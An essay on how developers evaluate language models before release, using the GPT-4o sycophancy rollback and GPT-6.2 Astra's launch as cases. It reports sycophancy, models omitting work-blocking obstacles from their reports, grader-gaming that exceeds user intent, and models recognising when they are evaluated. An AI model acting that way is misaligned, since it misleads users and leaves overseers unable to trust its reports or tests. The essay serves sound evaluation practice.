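Running the same tasks repeatedly and with different wording exposes successes that came from luck. With 500 tasks, five wordings and eight runs of each, the model has to write 20,000 answers instead of 500, so it makes sense to concentrate this testing on tasks where even an occasional failure would be serious. If the developer measures only agreement between runs, an error that the model makes every time will go unnoticed.

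A model judge can assess clarity or tone in thousands of answers overnight, but it may approve answers that are padded or overconfident. People need about 200 hours, at five minutes each, to make the 2,401 comparisons required for a margin of error of two percentage points, which costs about $6,000 at $30 an hour. But they can report that an explanation confused them, and an expert who spends hours with a model may notice a fault that nobody had written a test for. However, raters seldom find out what happens when someone acts on an answer.

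In a limited live test, or A/B test, a small share of users get the new version, and the developer compares their behavior with that of other users. The test covers requests that no test writer thought of, but it can miss faults that users enjoy, and small changes take a lot of data to detect. If users give a thumbs-down to 4 percent of the answers they rate, a developer needs about 39,000 rated answers per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 4.4 percent.

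Monitoring is best at finding rare faults. A fault that affects one answer in 10,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 prompts. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. If each person made one request a week, they would encounter the fault about 50,000 times a week.

### How far the layers agree

Developers could skip expensive layers of evaluation if cheap ones always agreed with them. Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) tested for this agreement in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, using four chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They paid 2,104 people to compare the models' answers with those of GPT-3.5 in 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people rated each pair on a seven-point scale. They sorted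 these ratings into 55 categories and correlated them with the models' scores on 160 automatic benchmarks.

Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings. One of the best predictors was a test of whether a model follows instructions that go against its usual behavior. The researchers also predicted each model's human ratings from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to the other three models, and most predictions were close to the actual ratings.

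For safety and two categories of adversarial prompts, however, models with better benchmark scores got worse ratings. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break the rules more easily, or that the safety benchmarks may be poor. Ratings for open question answering and language assistance were uncorrelated with most benchmarks. Language assistance includes requests such as making a note to a neighbor about a parking space friendlier, which depend heavily on wording and tone.

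Four models are very few for conclusions like these. With four data points, two unrelated measures have a correlation above 0.8 about one time in ten, assuming normally distributed scores. The researchers also found that three underlying dimensions accounted for all the correlations, but three dimensions are always enough when there are only four models.

The four models were also built in nearly the same way and differed mainly in size. Any two measures that improve with size will therefore correlate across them, much as mean loss ranked models well in Guo and colleagues' control group. A release decision usually compares two versions of a model with different post-training, and the layers of evaluation can then disagree about which is better. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 with checkers alone, its score on checkable instructions rose while its win rate with a model judge fell.

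Agreement between layers is most reassuring when they are likely to make different mistakes. If three layers each miss 30 percent of serious faults independently, only 2.7 percent get past all three, but if they all miss the same faults, 30 percent still do.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o passed several layers of evaluation that all failed to catch its sycophancy. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review. Staff ran offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Experts then talked with the model at length, in sessions informally called "vibe checks", and other staff ran safety tests, mostly for harm that a malicious user might cause. Finally, a small number of users tried the model in a live test.

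The offline tests looked good, and the users in the live test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style than about flattery. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although researchers at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. The company decided the positive results outweighed the testers' unease.

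The release began on Thursday, April 24, and was complete the next day. VentureBeat (2025) reported that users soon complained of uncritical praise for almost any idea, and even of support for delusions. By Sunday, OpenAI's monitoring had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

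OpenAI first explained on April 29 that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On May 2, it published a longer account listing several changes to training, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, which may have favored agreeable answers and weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

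The live test also used thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. This made it a poor check on this change, because a model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably earn more of them whether or not its advice is good. The offline tests could have provided an independent check, but they didn't include the right questions.

After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It said it would formally consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the live test looks good. It planned to give expert testing more weight and, for some releases, to let volunteers try a model early. It promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

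OpenAI calls the release "the wrong call", but a rule that lets one uneasy tester stop any update would also block some good ones. Neither account reports how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If testers object to 80 percent of bad updates and 20 percent of good ones, and one update in ten is bad, only 31 percent of the updates they object to are bad. That is too few to justify an automatic veto but enough to justify a few more days of testing. In this case, testing the model on a few hundred questions containing a user's mistaken belief, like those Shapira and colleagues later used, might have exposed the problem.

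### GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2

A developer can also make a model's writing worse by focusing on other abilities. Users complained for weeks that GPT-5.2's prose was harder to read than that of earlier models, especially GPT-4.5, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026). Altman agreed at a meeting with developers on January 26, 2026, saying "I think we just screwed that up." He said the company had prioritized coding and reasoning, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*.

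The users who complained probably preferred the less capable model, since GPT-4.5 scored below even o3, a reasoning model older than GPT-5.2, on Kaplan's index. A release process that relied on reasoning benchmarks would have missed what these users disliked.

GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper companion Sol, released in November 2026, also improved in some ways and got worse in others. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they do better on demanding tasks while using fewer output tokens. They also took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Someone reading a report that leaves out the obstacle may find it clear and well organized, and never learn that part of the job is missing.

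OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the models, describes a fault under the heading "Blocker Deception". OpenAI had a test for this fault before release, but had lacked one for sycophancy in 2025. It added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduced the omissions, and released both models.

In *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Keverenge (2026) reports other complaints from early testers, who described unproductive loops, tasks that the models ended too soon and confusing replies. OpenAI responded that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. If so, they had tested a different version from the one customers got, which is a good reason to repeat the important tests on the final version.

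Late fixes probably don't explain all of the criticism. Ten days after the launch, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) still described feedback on Astra as mostly negative, although the model matched Anthropic's Fable on Epoch's capabilities index. People who post opinions online are not a random sample of users, but Altman also acknowledged that OpenAI had more work to do to make the models "nice to work with".

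Even two assessments of "alignment" can reach opposite conclusions. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which Mowshowitz quotes, gave Astra 37.6 percent for alignment on a test called GDPx, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz considers Astra misaligned because it pursues what an automated grader would reward and often goes beyond what the user wanted. Both assessments may be right, because a model can protect personal data and still misjudge a request.

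### A release decision

When layers disagree, the developer needs a rule for combining them. Here are invented results for a candidate that might replace a company's current model:

| Measure | Current model | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 0.780 | 0.765 |
| Win rate against the current model | 50% | 54% |
| Answers that meet the stated conditions | 88% | 89% |
| Answers free of repetition loops | 99.8% | 99.0% |

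The candidate predicts text better and people prefer it, but it loops five times as often. Looping doesn't affect the loss and barely affects the win rate, which would fall by at most one point even if the candidate lost every comparison in which it loops.

An equally weighted average of the last three rows rises from 79.3 to 80.7 percent, so a developer who relied on it would release the candidate. The candidate's loop rate could rise to 5.2 percent before its average fell below the current model's. But even at its present rate, the candidate would produce 10,000 loops a day instead of 2,000, assuming a million answers a day and user requests like those in the test.

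A hard limit prevents gains elsewhere from making up for a serious fault. If the limit on looping is 0.3 percent, a candidate that loops more often than that fails, whatever its win rate. The developer should choose the limit before seeing the results, to reduce the temptation to set it just above the candidate's score. The limit should also stay the same from one release to the next. If each version may loop 0.1 percentage points more often than the one before it, ten releases can add a full point.

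Checking a hard limit requires a large test. With 5,000 prompts, the current model would loop 10 times and the candidate 50 times, a difference far larger than chance would explain. With 500 prompts, the counts would be one and five, and the difference could easily be luck.

Good models will also sometimes fail a limit by chance. A model whose true looping rate is 0.2 percent has about a 5 percent chance of exceeding 0.3 percent in a test of 5,000 prompts. If a company has 20 such limits, and the model has the same 5 percent chance of failing each one independently, it has a more than 60 percent chance of failing at least one. A sensible response to a narrow failure is to repeat the test with new prompts, under a rule fixed in advance, because a model that can be retested until it passes isn't held to any limit.

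Weighted averages work better for qualities that users would trade against each other. Many people would accept a slightly longer answer for a clearer explanation, and a developer can choose weights that reflect this. The averages are useful for ranking candidates that have passed every hard limit.

In this example, the developer might reduce the loops with a repetition penalty. But such penalties have side effects, so the developer has to repeat every layer of evaluation, including those the candidate had already passed.

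The developer still has to decide which faults get a hard limit and how strict it should be. In 2025, OpenAI promised to consider deception and reliability as reasons to block a release. In 2026, it found that the GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention obstacles, but released them anyway and relied on added instructions to reduce the problem. That may have been reasonable, but it means the promise did not rule out releasing a model that had become worse in one of these respects.

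### Keeping tests out of training

A test becomes less informative once developers train on it, as probably happened with IFEval and with the thumbs ratings for GPT-4o. A developer can use one set of prompts for everyday work and reserve another for release decisions. The reserved set should contain different kinds of tasks from the everyday set, since rewording the same tasks may only measure the model's familiarity with them. If a model judge or reward model provided the training reward, a different judge should evaluate the release.

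Developers can also raise a model's reported test score without training on the test, by choosing which results to report. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, gave the highest score at any effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before answering. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who say that rerunning tests under different conditions is quick and "better for their marketing". They add that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran the tests.

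A model's best scores on different tests may come from different settings, so customers may not be able to get them all at once. If a model scores 74 percent on one test and 58 percent on another at medium effort, and 70 and 63 percent at high effort, reporting the best score on each test gives 74 and 63 percent, which neither setting achieves. A release test should use the settings that customers will get.

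Keeping tests secret is not enough if a model can recognize them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. He expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar alignment scores for the two models as a sign that alignment has worsened. Live tests and monitoring help because a model has less reason to treat ordinary requests as tests. Developers can compare how often a fault appears in tests and in real use, but only if they can detect it in both. For example, researchers can easily count how often a model fails to report a missing file when they removed the file themselves, but such omissions are much harder to find in a customer's project.
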